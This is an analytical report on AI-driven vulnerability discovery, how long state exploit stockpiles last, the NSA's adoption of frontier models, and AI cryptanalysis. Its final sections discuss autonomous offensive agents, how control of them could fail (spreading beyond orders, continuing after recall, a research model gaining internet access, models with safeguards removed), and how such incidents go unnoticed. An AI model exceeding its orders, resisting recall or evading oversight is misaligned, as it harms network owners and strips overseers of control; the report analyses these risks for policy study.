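| Meaning of rediscovery | An outsider publishes a flaw that the group kept secret | A second party reports a flaw that somebody has already reported |
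| Time observed | Up to 14 years | From the first report to the patch |
| Rate | 5.76% in the median year | 12.7% overall, from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android |

Much of the difference probably comes from who was searching and which flaws they were looking for. People who report flaws for rewards often examine the same products with similar tools, while Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit developers look for different flaws and use different techniques. Severity may matter too. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes, told Herr and colleagues that its bug hunters rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe flaws and 28.1% of those at the next severity level down. Herr and colleagues warned that nobody outside the agencies knows how secret stockpiles differ from ordinary flaws, and they removed a thought experiment about them from their revised paper.

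Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raises another problem with the RAND study. The study measured how often vulnerabilities became public, but critics of government secrecy worry more about rival agencies finding the same vulnerabilities and keeping quiet. Such secret rediscovery matters for deciding whether to disclose a vulnerability, but much less for the size of a stockpile, because an exploit still works when a rival has it too.

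Some people in the trade thought exploits had much shorter lives. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown of the exploit seller Exodus puts the average life at closer to one year and the maximum at three. The nine exploits that BUSBY bought from outsiders give some support to his estimate. Two stopped working when developers revised the code, and the other seven lasted less than a year and a half on average.

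None of these figures necessarily applies today. Outsiders who found BUSBY's vulnerabilities often did so within a year, so an exploit that had survived several years might have seemed fairly safe. Age offers less protection now that a model has found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD and a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD.

### When do defenders find what attackers hold?

Timothée Chauvin, who worked with Epoch AI on its study of Mythos, has proposed a simple model in which an attacker's usable stock is the vulnerabilities it has found minus those that defenders have also found and fixed. The size of the overlap depends on how thoroughly defenders search.

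Suppose a program has 1,000 serious vulnerabilities, and an agency and the program's maker each find 50 of them at random. On average, only two or three will be the same, so the agency will keep about 47 even if the maker fixes everything it finds. If the maker instead finds 800, those will include about 40 of the agency's 50.

Chauvin calls these two situations sparse and dense searching. He argues that searching used to be sparse because it took so much skilled labour. Fuzzing did not change this, since somebody has to set it up for each program and it misses many kinds of flaw. An AI agent needs far less preparation, so defenders can search much more code.

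He estimates that Mythos Preview, together with earlier tools, found 70–80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code it reviewed. This is an informal guess, since nobody can count the flaws that remain. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel in October gives some reason to doubt it. OpenAI's agents found enough flaws for 948 exploits, even though Anthropic's researchers had already run several thousand scans of the kernel with Mythos Preview. Either the earlier scans covered only part of the kernel or the model missed many flaws.

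Intensive searching can empty a stockpile only if the supply of flaws is limited. In *Cybersecurity after Mythos*, MTS recalls security expert Dan Geer's question of whether you can count the vulnerabilities in software as you might count frogs in a pond. MTS thinks the early Mythos results suggest that you can, because if the supply were endless, the model should have found something like a thousand 27-year-old flaws in OpenBSD, not one. Ozment (2005) found that reports of flaws in OpenBSD's old code declined over time, which also suggests depletion.

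But OpenBSD is much smaller and more carefully written than most software. Schneier (2026) predicts that the number of vulnerabilities found will keep rising as AI improves, then fall as the models run out of flaws to find. He does not know how high the number will go or when it will start to fall. A fall could mean either that few flaws remain or that the current models can't find the rest.

### How much would an agency lose?

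A second invented example separates finding a vulnerability from fixing it. An agency holds 100 exploits, each based on one vulnerability. Sixty of the vulnerabilities are in code that defenders scan with AI, and AI finds 75% of those, in line with Chauvin's estimate. Defenders now know of 45 of the agency's vulnerabilities, but all 100 exploits still work because none of the vulnerabilities has been fixed yet.

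If makers then patch 12% of the 45, the agency loses about five exploits, close to what BUSBY lost in a typical year. Maintainers had fixed roughly that share of Anthropic's reported open-source findings by November 2026. If makers patch 90%, the agency loses about 40. Outsiders took 14 years to expose 90% of BUSBY's collection.

Slow patching limits how many exploits states lose. With only 12% of the known flaws patched, an AI that found all 60 vulnerabilities in the scanned code would raise the loss from about five exploits to seven. Doubling the number of patches with the same AI would raise it to nearly 11. Defenders who want to empty foreign stockpiles may therefore gain more from paying maintainers to patch flaws than from a stronger model.

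The example assumes that AI finds an agency's vulnerabilities as easily as any others. When tested on known vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered about nine in ten, which suggests that AI can find most of what people have found. But the model may have learned about some of them in training, and an agency's best-hidden vulnerabilities never appear in such a test.

Exploit chains would fail more often than single exploits, because one patch can break a whole chain. If makers patch each flaw with a probability of 40%, independently of the others, a chain of three flaws survives only about 22% of the time. At 5%, it survives about 86% of the time. However, the owner may need to replace only one link to repair a broken chain.

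#### Published and installed patches

The 40 lost exploits still work on machines that have not installed the patches. The agency may be unable to use any of them on a minister's phone that updates itself overnight, but it may still have all 40 for a pump controller that nobody has updated since 2015.

Other attackers can also learn from the patch where the flaw was. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* describes a system that Google's researchers found on a server left open to the internet. It ran around the clock, compared popular website software before and after security fixes, wrote attacks and, without human approval, launched them at sites that still used the old version. Google reported in November 2026 that it had not previously seen attackers use AI to find and exploit flaws without a human in the loop.

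A patch can therefore make one agency's zero-day an N-day that every other attacker can use. The anonymous operator of this system seemed most interested in French media and education websites. The case does not show that AI can exploit patches for better-protected products equally well. But AI can read a patch before most owners can install it, as the Firefox and Windows experiments also suggest.

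Chauvin expects AI to let attackers use many more published flaws. About 4,000 vulnerabilities received a critical rating in 2025, while CISA added only about 240 to its list of those used in attacks. He thinks attackers mostly lacked the time to exploit the rest, though some critical flaws are hard to exploit or give attackers nothing they want. The increase he expects had not happened on a large scale by mid-2026, when the number of known exploited flaws was growing much more slowly than the number of published ones.

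Patches sometimes fail as well. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, describes a test in which AI agents wrote patches for 63 crashes from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. Even with the best agent, about 20% of the patches passed every automatic check but were wrong. Some enlarged the memory that was overflowing without correcting the calculation that caused the overflow. A defender who trusts such a patch may consider the flaw fixed when an agency's exploit needs only a small change to work again.

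### Where would replacements come from?

#### The same models

Agencies and their suppliers can also use AI to search for flaws. The newsletter Resilient Cyber relayed reports that the NSA was using Mythos. According to ITPro's *Google says AI is now being used to build zero-days*, groups in China, North Korea and Russia have shown particular interest in using AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities. One group used Google's Gemini to research flaws in the built-in software of TP-Link routers. Another sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them.

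If exploits last seven years on average, an agency can maintain a stockpile of 63 by adding nine a year. If AI-assisted patching cut the average life to one year, the agency would have to add 63 a year.

Using AI to refill stockpiles looks feasible for some software, since OpenAI's Linux exploits cost only about $1,300 each, including the search for the flaws. No public result suggests that AI could supply complete iPhone exploit chains at a similar price. An agency might therefore easily replace its exploits for ordinary servers while its supply of phone exploits shrinks.

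The speed of exploit development also affects how many exploits an agency needs to keep. BUSBY took a median of 22 days to turn a vulnerability into a working exploit, and people in the trade told Ablon and Bogart that finding the vulnerability usually took longer. If AI cuts both steps to a few days, an agency can build some exploits when it needs them, so it could keep a smaller stockpile without losing capability.

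Private suppliers can also use AI to refill their stocks. Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching* notes that in 2025 spyware companies topped Google's list of groups exploiting zero-days, ahead of states such as China. The Israeli company NSO Group reportedly kept several zero-days and moved from one to the next as software makers patched them. The article argues that AI will make zero-days cheaper to supply and let less skilled companies enter the market. States that buy exploits would then find replacements more easily, although AI may also let some of them find their own instead.

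#### New code

The Internet Governance Project distinguishes the backlog of old flaws from the flow of new ones introduced by software changes. Anthropic's Project Glasswing mainly addresses the backlog. Software makers have to search each change for flaws before release to stop the flow, as Google now does daily for Chrome. Chauvin expects this to make new code largely free of vulnerabilities. He may be right about large, well-funded makers, but much new code comes from companies that don't search it at all.

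Changes to code can destroy exploits as well as create opportunities for them. Several developers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits died because of ordinary revisions, not because somebody had discovered the flaw. BUSBY's records don't fit this well, since they list 21 deaths from revisions and 69 from security patches.

A new software version can also make a flaw exploitable. BUSBY had found a flaw that it could not exploit in the 32-bit version of one system, but the same flaw became exploitable when the 64-bit version came out, and it lasted for more than five years. Both effects should speed up as developers use AI to rewrite software faster.

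#### Closed systems

Outsiders find it harder to search software for flaws when they can't read its source code, but the maker can read it. Agencies therefore can't count on keeping an exploit secret in a large closed product such as Windows if the maker searches it thoroughly. They can keep flaws secret more easily in products whose makers don't search, or in equipment that Western defenders rarely see, such as the Chinese firewalls that some of the NSA's leaked tools attacked.

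Flaws can also stay hidden in copied code. In one of BUSBY's cases, Microsoft fixed a flaw that allowed a sandbox escape, but another company had copied the vulnerable code into its own product, where the flaw stayed secret. Defenders could use AI to search for such copies systematically, but only in products they can examine.

#### Old devices

Defenders' discoveries have little effect on some exploits. Ablon and Bogart call a vulnerability "immortal" if the product no longer receives updates, and 13 of BUSBY's 207 exploits targeted such vulnerabilities. Another 21 no longer worked on the current version of a product but still worked on older ones. Together these made up about a sixth of the collection.

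Many operations can succeed by exploiting old devices. Volt Typhoon entered infrastructure networks through internet-facing equipment, which owners often keep for years after the maker stops supporting it. AI can add exploits for unsupported equipment to a stockpile without causing existing ones to be lost, because a model can find new flaws in an abandoned router but nobody will write patches for them.

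### Do two users of one model find the same flaws?

Chauvin thinks that if an agency and a software maker run the same model on the same code, their results will probably overlap a lot, which would favour the defender. The firm Echo found very little overlap, but it compared three different models. No published experiment has measured the overlap between two independent users of one model.

The two users could find different flaws by chance alone. If each run of a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a particular flaw, a maker that runs the model 1,000 times has about a 37% chance of missing that flaw, even if an agency has already found it. With 3,000 runs, the chance of missing it falls to about 5%.

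On this view, the overlap depends as much on budgets as on models. An agency can concentrate its money on the few products its targets use, while defenders as a whole must cover everything. A company like Google can probably outspend any agency on its own browser, but the maker of a specialised gateway cannot.

Any given model will be unable to find some flaws however often it is run, so all its users will miss them. An agency's exploit would be more likely to last if the agency found it by other means, such as human experts, a specially trained model or stolen source code. Chauvin notes that attackers already concentrate on code they know nobody has fuzzed. Similarly, an agency could run public models on the software its exploits target to learn which exploits others are likely to find.

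Federal News Network's *The AI arms race everyone’s ignoring* (2026), an article by a member of the security firm Xint, reports that Xint reproduced several of Mythos Preview's findings and discovered 12 more zero-days in the same code. The reproduction is weak evidence that separate searchers independently find the same flaws, because Anthropic had already announced them. The 12 extra zero-days are more informative, since they suggest that a second searcher with a different system can still find many flaws after the first has finished.

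### Who expects stockpiles to run dry?

The entrepreneur Steve Blank (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos*, predicts that defenders will find and patch zero-days that states have held for years, and that intelligence sources will "go dark" as a result. He expects agencies to suffer badly at first and rush to find replacements with their own AI. He thinks they will have enough money and good enough models, but may not be able to change quickly enough. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, describes a similar threat to the supply.

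Blank also asserts that some of the flaws Mythos Preview found were state exploits built over decades. He gives no evidence, and nobody has publicly matched any of the model's findings to an agency's stockpile. The closest known case is the SQLite flaw that Google's Big Sleep found in 2025. Attackers already knew about it, but Google did not link them to a state.

Agencies that expect to lose their exploits might use them while they can. *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, an online essay, discusses this possibility and gives several reasons to doubt it. AI may not find the kinds of flaws behind the most valuable exploits. A rare opportunity may be worth so much more than an ordinary one that it still makes sense to wait for it. An agency that expects to have a strong model soon may also care too little about losing its old exploits to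 rush to use them.

Chauvin expects defenders to benefit in the end. Once they have fixed most old flaws and search new code before release, attackers should have few zero-days left. He expects a difficult transition in 2026 and 2027, when each patch exposes the people who have not installed it. He is optimistic only about finding flaws. He thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders with writing exploits and with live intrusions, and that intrusions may remain a serious problem long after zero-days become scarce.

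Rob Joyce, the former head of the NSA's hacking unit, focuses more on systems that defenders will never fix. In *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse* (2026), he welcomes the protection of a few major platforms but points to industrial systems, applications that nobody has touched in a decade, and devices that will never receive another update. He expects capable adversaries to search those first because they will find the most vulnerabilities there.

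These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because the three men have different software in mind. Blank's prediction best fits phones, browsers and cloud services, whose makers can search their own code and deliver updates to most users within days or weeks. Brokers also offer the most money for exploits in these products. Joyce's warning fits the routers and control systems that a state might use to prepare sabotage. An agency that relies on reading officials' phones therefore has more to lose from AI than one that wants access to power companies. An agency that does both may lose in the first area and gain in the second.

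### Why can access outlast the exploit?

Ablon and Bogart distinguish losing an exploit from losing access, because an implant can keep working after a patch closes the vulnerability used to install it, as in the shipbuilder example. Blank equates the two in claiming that sources will go dark. The attack system that Google found could also plant a hidden back door on a web server, which can remain after the owner installs the patch.

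Some access depends on a continuing supply of exploits. Implants that exist only in memory, like DoublePulsar, don't survive the restart that a patch often requires. The intruder then has to break in again after the patch has closed the original way in. NSO Group's rotation of exploits suggests that spyware companies face a similar problem on phones. An implant may also rely on a second vulnerability to keep its privileges or survive an update, and patching that vulnerability can disable the implant.

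An agency that fears others will rediscover the flaws behind its exploits can protect itself by using some of the exploits early to place lasting implants in networks it expects to need. BUSBY's developers and others in the trade did not believe that customers' operations had exposed any of their vulnerabilities. This suggests that careful use carries a modest risk, though customers did not tell them how they used the exploits. Using exploits early also replaces the risk of rediscovery with the risk that defenders will find the implants, and more defenders now have AI to help them look.

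## Where is autonomous offensive capability likely to mature first?

The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 carried out a whole intrusion without human direction, but they were noisy and lost their access within days. A mature system would get into a particular, well-defended network, do what its operator wanted and stay unnoticed for as long as the operation required. Nobody has publicly shown one. The first could come from an agency that develops its own AI, a civilian laboratory, or an agency that runs a laboratory's model.

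The first capable model and the first deployed system may appear in different places. A laboratory could have a capable model for months without ever deliberately using it against a real target. An agency could send a weaker agent into a network it has studied for years, because the agent would have less to work out.

### What do agencies have that laboratories lack?

Agencies can lawfully practise on real targets, while an American company that breaks into a computer without permission commits a crime, even if it does so only to test a model. The US military has had the authority to run cyber operations as a traditional military activity since 2018, according to *Pentagon cyber chief* (Otto, 2026). The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review certain weapons before anyone develops or fields them, but it exempts cyber operations. Commanders and lawyers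 still have to approve those operations under other rules.

Agencies also have a head start on getting into networks. In MeriTalk's *Federal Officials*, the White House cybersecurity official Nick Polk points out that attackers still have to "get into the network" before they can exploit the flaws inside it. The NSA is already inside many networks, so it could let an AI agent start from an existing foothold.

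Past operations produce records of what the operators did, which security products they encountered and how long their access lasted. An agency could use these records to train an agent to stay hidden, or at least to test whether it does. But an intruder who loses access often can't tell which step gave the operation away, so many records lack the information an agent would need to learn from. The sample is also small, since US services carried out only 231 offensive operations in 2011, while a model can make thousands of attempts on a copy of a target in a day. The data may not be ready to use either. Cyber Command's budget request for 2026 included a new $5 million AI project, partly to set standards for labelling the data the command collects.

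The US armed forces have a strong motive to automate. Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's top civilian official for cyber policy, said in September 2026 that demand for cyber operations "far exceeds the supply". She wants the department to become "an AI-first organization". Outsiders have difficulty judging what the forces can already do. For example, President Trump said a cyberattack caused power cuts during the operation to seize Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro, but experts told CyberScoop that the physical attacks alone could explain them.

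### Military research on automated offence

Publicly known military research on automating cyber operations began well before large language models. The systems in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, attacked each other's programs without human help, and the NSA's TURBINE system was already using fixed rules to control implants. Other programmes came closer to automating whole operations.

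DARPA announced Plan X in 2012 and budgeted $110 million for it. It was meant to give commanders a map of networks on which they could plan an operation and follow its progress. DARPA explicitly excluded research on finding vulnerabilities or making cyberweapons. The project later became IKE, which Cyber Command took over in 2021. IKE helps people plan and direct operations, so it automates the staff work around an intrusion more than the intrusion itself.

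A DARPA programme from 2017, Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems, went further. It aimed to clean up botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals or states control. The researchers wanted software that would identify infected networks, build large numbers of exploits for known flaws (N-days) and use them to get in. Autonomous agents would then move through each network and disable the hostile software. Apart from its benign purpose, this is an autonomous offensive system that uses N-days. There is no public evidence that the military has used it on real botnets.

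Edward Snowden told Wired in 2014 that the NSA was developing MonsterMind, a system that would detect incoming attacks and could strike back with no human involved. His account is almost the only public evidence for it.

Recent spending is easier to document. A budget law of July 2025 gave Cyber Command $250 million to expand its AI work. In November 2025, Forbes reported that the command had signed a contract worth up to $12.6 million with Twenty, a start-up that develops AI for attacking many targets at once. These records show that the military has wanted automated offence for more than a decade and has lately been buying it from companies, but they don't show that it ever had a system that could improvise inside a defended network.

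### How far ahead were agencies in cryptography?

The best argument for a secret lead in AI comes from cryptography, where agencies have several times known things years before the public did.

| Discovery | Known in secret | Found or published openly | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | 1970, at GCHQ | 1976 | About 6 years |
| The method now called RSA | 1973, at GCHQ | 1977 | About 4 years |
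| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974, at IBM and the NSA | 1990 | At least 16 years |
| The certificate forgery in Flame | By about 2010 | General method in 2007 | None in the general method |

Public-key encryption lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. James Ellis of GCHQ worked out that it was possible, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later discovered the same method independently, and it became known as RSA after their initials. GCHQ revealed its work only in 1997.

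Differential cryptanalysis breaks ciphers by tracing how small changes in a message affect the encrypted result. IBM's researchers found it while designing the cipher DES and strengthened DES against it. They kept it secret after the NSA warned them that the United States would lose an advantage over other countries if they published it. The academics Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique in 1990, and IBM admitted in 1994 that it had known about it when designing DES.

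Flame, an espionage program that researchers discovered in 2012, spread by posing as a Windows update. Its developers forged a Microsoft certificate by creating two different documents with the same hash. Civilian researchers had already published a way to do this, but one of them, Marc Stevens, found that Flame's developers had used an unpublished variant. The Washington Post attributed the program to the United States and Israel. By then, the agencies were no longer far ahead of strong civilian researchers.

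In the two oldest fields, the public learned of governments' lead only after civilians had caught up, so the lack of disclosures today is weak evidence that no such lead exists in AI. But training a frontier model is harder to hide than developing public-key encryption, which a few mathematicians could do in secret with paper. Training requires huge numbers of chips, a great deal of electricity and hundreds of specialists whom companies also want to hire. An agency could more easily hide a clever way of using a model than the creation of a better one.

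### AI enters the agencies' old field

In 2026 laboratories' models began to produce new results in cryptanalysis, the breaking of codes, which agencies once led.

| Announced in 2026 | Target | Result | Effect on systems in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | HAWK, a proposed signature scheme | An attack that effectively halves its key strength | None, because nobody had deployed it |
| July | Versions of the cipher AES with fewer rounds | A faster attack | None on full AES |
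| Early November | 1024-bit RSA | A way past older signature protections, and a weakness concerning the factoring of keys in bulk | Limited to legacy keys |
| 30 November | Some structured lattice problems | A faster algorithm for quantum computers | None on the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA |
| 2 and 5 December | Undisclosed cryptography in current use | Unpublished mathematical weaknesses | No "immediate and widespread threat", according to US agencies |

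Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the July results, which include a better attack on HAWK, then a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that resist quantum computers. Experts had examined HAWK for over two years before Mythos Preview found the attack in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* explains that HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and that the attack exploits a symmetry in it that nobody had noticed. One agent tried to dismiss the idea as infeasible, but a second worked out how to use it. The researcher in charge was not a lattice specialist and mostly managed the project.

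The HAWK attack is easy to verify because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys, as the blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out. The AES result is a subtler speed-up, and even a machine-checked proof of it needs an expert to confirm that it proves the right statement.

Google DeepMind's agents found the two RSA weaknesses within weeks, with guidance from human experts. The lattice algorithm came from an unreleased Claude model, and an outside panel of cryptographers confirmed that the algorithm does not break the current standards.

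The disclosure that matters most for the comparison with agencies came on 5 December, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the government and withheld the methods. British officials said these findings were separate from the lattice papers, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and AI Firms Issue Joint Statement Backing Post-Quantum Encryption* (2026).

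In the official warnings of 2 December, the NSA described a "significant threat" but also signed a second statement that ruled out an immediate and widespread one. Business Standard's *US tech firms urge shift to advanced encryption 'as soon as possible'* could not reconcile the two, but the fuller wording in WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* makes them easier to fit together. The NSA was counting the discoveries together with future quantum computers, and it warned that adversaries were already storing encrypted data to decrypt later, so the threat could be serious without being immediate.

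#### Did the laboratories surprise the NSA?

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the AI companies' progress "spooked" the NSA. He writes, mostly without naming sources, that the companies have not broken encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. He also reports that the administration asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the New York Times also described such a request, and that the NSA did not immediately respond when AFP asked about it.

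If VandeHei is right, civilian laboratories have overtaken the NSA in part of its speciality. But an agency that already knew of the weaknesses would have had the same reason to ask for a pause. In the 1970s the NSA wanted IBM to keep quiet about a technique the agency already knew. The public warning doesn't show whether the NSA knew of these weaknesses either, since it was already urging everyone to replace the older cryptography because of quantum computers. The episode does show that two companies can now find such weaknesses separately, which makes any secret the NSA holds in this area harder to keep.

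Cryptanalysis, like exploit building, is offline work. A model can test a mathematical attack without any defender noticing, so these results don't show that the laboratories lead in running live operations.

### Why do laboratories have the best models?

The HAWK case shows the value of general training, because the model that found the attack also writes exploits, moves through networks on a cyber range and can read unfamiliar configuration files. An intrusion requires many kinds of knowledge, so an agency that trained a narrow hacking system from scratch would have to recreate much of what a general model already learns.

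Few agencies could afford that much computing. In May 2026 the New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies lacked enough of Nvidia's newest chips even to run the current models of OpenAI and others. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* adds that Mythos also ran on older chips, which supposedly made it the only quick solution for the NSA's classified networks. The White House had approved $9 billion for new chips, subject to Congress. That is about 14 times the 2013 budget planned for the NSA's GENIE programme, but it would mainly let the agencies run models developed by others.

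An agency could instead download an open-weight model and train it further on its own operational records. This would take far less computing, and nobody outside the agency would need to know. The agency would start some months behind the frontier but might gain an advantage in stealth, the skill that public tests measure least. This is the most plausible way for an agency to get ahead alone, although it would still be building on a company's model.

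The laboratories have not released their strongest models, so published benchmark results understate what they have. An unreleased model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion, and unreleased models found the December weaknesses. But the laboratories have no lawful way to practise long, hidden operations on unwilling targets, and little commercial reason to train models for them. A laboratory is likely to have the first model that could run a mature operation, but it may never find out that the model can do so.

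### How did the NSA adopt frontier models in 2026?

#### April and May

Two sources told Axios in April that the NSA was using Mythos Preview. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was then trying to block Anthropic as a supplier because the company refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*, British intelligence services also had access through AISI.

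In May Politico, citing three unnamed people, reported that the NSA and Cyber Command had set up a joint task force to put commercial AI models on their most highly classified networks. General Joshua Rudd, who leads both, had announced it in an internal email two weeks earlier. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* reports that a Cyber Command officer would lead the work and that the NSA's AI Security Center would supply most of the technical expertise. According to Cybersec Italia's *AI, il Pentagono lavora per potenziare le operazioni cyber offensive*, two sources had seen the email, and Rudd neither confirmed nor denied the plan.

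#### The Financial Times report

In early June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. The engineers were helping the NSA use the model and adapt it for specialised applications, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. The unnamed sources expected the model to help get into networks in countries such as China or Iran, but didn't know whether the engineers had a part in any active operation.

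TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* gives a more cautious account, in which the NSA first tested its own systems, then looked for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's, and was now exploring offensive uses. Exploring could mean anything from writing exploits against a copy of a target system to running an agent inside a foreign ministry's network. WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor the NSA had publicly confirmed the arrangement. The report is therefore moderate evidence that the NSA was preparing Mythos for offence, but hardly any evidence of autonomous operations.

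#### The loss of access

On 12 June the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, after Amazon and other companies warned that users could get around the safeguards. Anthropic then shut the models down. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 23 June that the shutdown had cut off parts of the agency. Its headline links the loss of access to the Pentagon's dispute with the company, but *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) attributes it to the export order. The same week, Senator Warner's remarks about a test on classified systems also drew attention to the NSA's use of the model.

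The administration soon relented, and on 26 June it allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). By 1 July the company had also restored worldwide access to Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The NSA probably had its access back within about two weeks, but the episode showed that an agency can lose a supplier's model when another part of the government quarrels with the supplier, whereas the agency's own exploits would keep working.

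#### What officials have confirmed

On 27 August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said the agency was talking to developers because it wanted "access to all the models". The ExecutiveGov article *Tim Kosiba* links the talks to a June executive order that lets developers voluntarily give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. A separate directive told defence and intelligence agencies to use several suppliers, which would protect them from another interruption like the one in June.

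Kosiba did not name the models that the NSA uses or confirm that any company had given it an unreleased one. He said people would always have to "double-, triple-check" what the models produce and how the agency uses them. Officials have confirmed that the NSA wants frontier models and is negotiating for them. All claims about offensive use, the task force and the engineers on site come from unnamed sources, though several news organisations with different sources have given similar accounts.

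### Who would field a mature system first?

The first publicly known system to find and exploit flaws in real targets without human approval was one that Google found on an exposed server. It attacked unpatched websites and, as far as anyone knows, belonged to neither an agency nor a laboratory. Its anonymous operator didn't need stealth or a particular victim. Criminals will probably keep fielding autonomous systems first against easy targets, because they lose little when an attempt fails.

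Hard targets need preparation that few criminals can manage, and an agency running an AI laboratory's model is best placed to attack them. The agency can start from access it already holds, rehearse on a replica and draw on its experience of what defenders notice, while the model supplies the skill and labour. According to unconfirmed accounts, the NSA was using Mythos Preview in the month Anthropic announced it and was working on offensive uses two months later. Early access under the June order could shorten the delay further. At the meeting MeriTalk covered, Paul Lyons, a senior Pentagon cyber official, said the line between government and industry operations "is going to blur".

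Adoption can still be slow. The agency has to bring the model onto classified networks, find enough chips and persuade commanders to trust a system whose next step they can't predict. Testing whether the agent can stay hidden for months also takes months. Even if the model can work alone, a cautious agency might require a person to approve each important step. Kosiba's promise of human checks suggests that the NSA will do so at first, although people could check for legal compliance without approving every command.

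Most likely, therefore, a laboratory will train the first capable model, and an agency will then field the first mature system against hard targets. An agency that secretly adapted an older model, or a state that cares less about mistakes, could change this order.

### Could China be first?

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, were six to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. With that lag, they would reach Mythos Preview's April level by about October or November 2026. This is at the early end of the range Anthropic gave in the spring, when it predicted that comparable tools could be widely available within six to 24 months.

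The lag matters less for a state that already has access. Volt Typhoon has had access to American infrastructure networks for years, and an agent half a year behind may be good enough to use it. Chinese agencies can also run an open-weight model on their own machines, where no foreign company can monitor them or cut them off. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign instead used Claude, presumably because it was better than the domestic models then available, and Anthropic detected the campaign.

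A model that could quickly build exploits from vulnerability reports would make China's mandatory reporting more useful for attacks. Human developers could spend much of the time before a patch is released building an exploit. If an agent built it in hours, an agency with access to the reports could use the exploit for nearly all of that time. Faster exploit development would help with the early stages of an intrusion, but it wouldn't make an agent better at staying hidden.

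China may also have stronger models than its public ones, since its companies could be holding them back, as the American companies do. A state could also remove most of its lag at once by stealing a model's weights, if it had the chips to run the model. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third of five levels on RAND's security scale. At that level they could resist ordinary attacks but not espionage by foreign states, according to Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026).

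On the public evidence, China is unlikely to train the first capable model, but it has a better chance of deploying the first autonomous system, especially for sabotage, where its existing access to networks is valuable and an agent might have to act quickly in a crisis.

### Where could control fail first, and who would notice?

An operator loses control of an agent when the agent does something the operator did not intend and the operator can't promptly stop it. Where this could happen and who could see it also depend on who deploys such agents first.

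#### In a laboratory

If laboratories develop this capability first, they could lose control of a model during training or testing, before it has any users. The July incidents were small examples. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access.

A laboratory owns the machines and keeps the records, so it is well placed to notice incidents if it reviews those records. Anthropic overlooked some of its own incidents for months. Victims can also reveal incidents. Hugging Face detected its intruder and disclosed the intrusion publicly, which the target of a foreign intelligence service would rarely do.

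#### In an agency

An agency that built its own AI agents could lose control of one inside a foreign network. The agent might spread further than its orders allowed, or keep working after the operators tried to recall it. A hidden implant may contact its controllers only rarely, so an order to stop could arrive late. The defenders would see a hostile intrusion but couldn't tell whether its actions were deliberate, so they might respond to accidental damage as if it were an attack.

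Parliamentary overseers and inspectors with security clearances depend largely on what an agency tells them. Outsiders may notice first, as they did with Stuxnet, which spread beyond the Iranian plant it was meant for. A security company in Belarus discovered it in 2010 while examining a customer's malfunctioning computer in Iran.

#### In an agency that uses a laboratory's model

When an agency uses a model on a classified network, the people who know the model and the people who can see what it does work for different organisations. A developer normally learns about misbehaviour by monitoring customers' use, which is how Anthropic caught the 2025 campaign, but it can't monitor a classified network unless the agency lets it. The developer's engineers on site could keep it informed, but only if they have permission to see the operations and report problems to their company.

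An agency also needs a model that does not refuse to attack. Nextgov/FCW describes Mythos 5 as a version for vetted groups with some cybersecurity safeguards removed. Fewer refusals mean one less check on an agent that exceeds its orders, though they don't by themselves make it do so. According to Otto, Sutton has named weakened safeguards and data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) among the risks that make AI different for the military.

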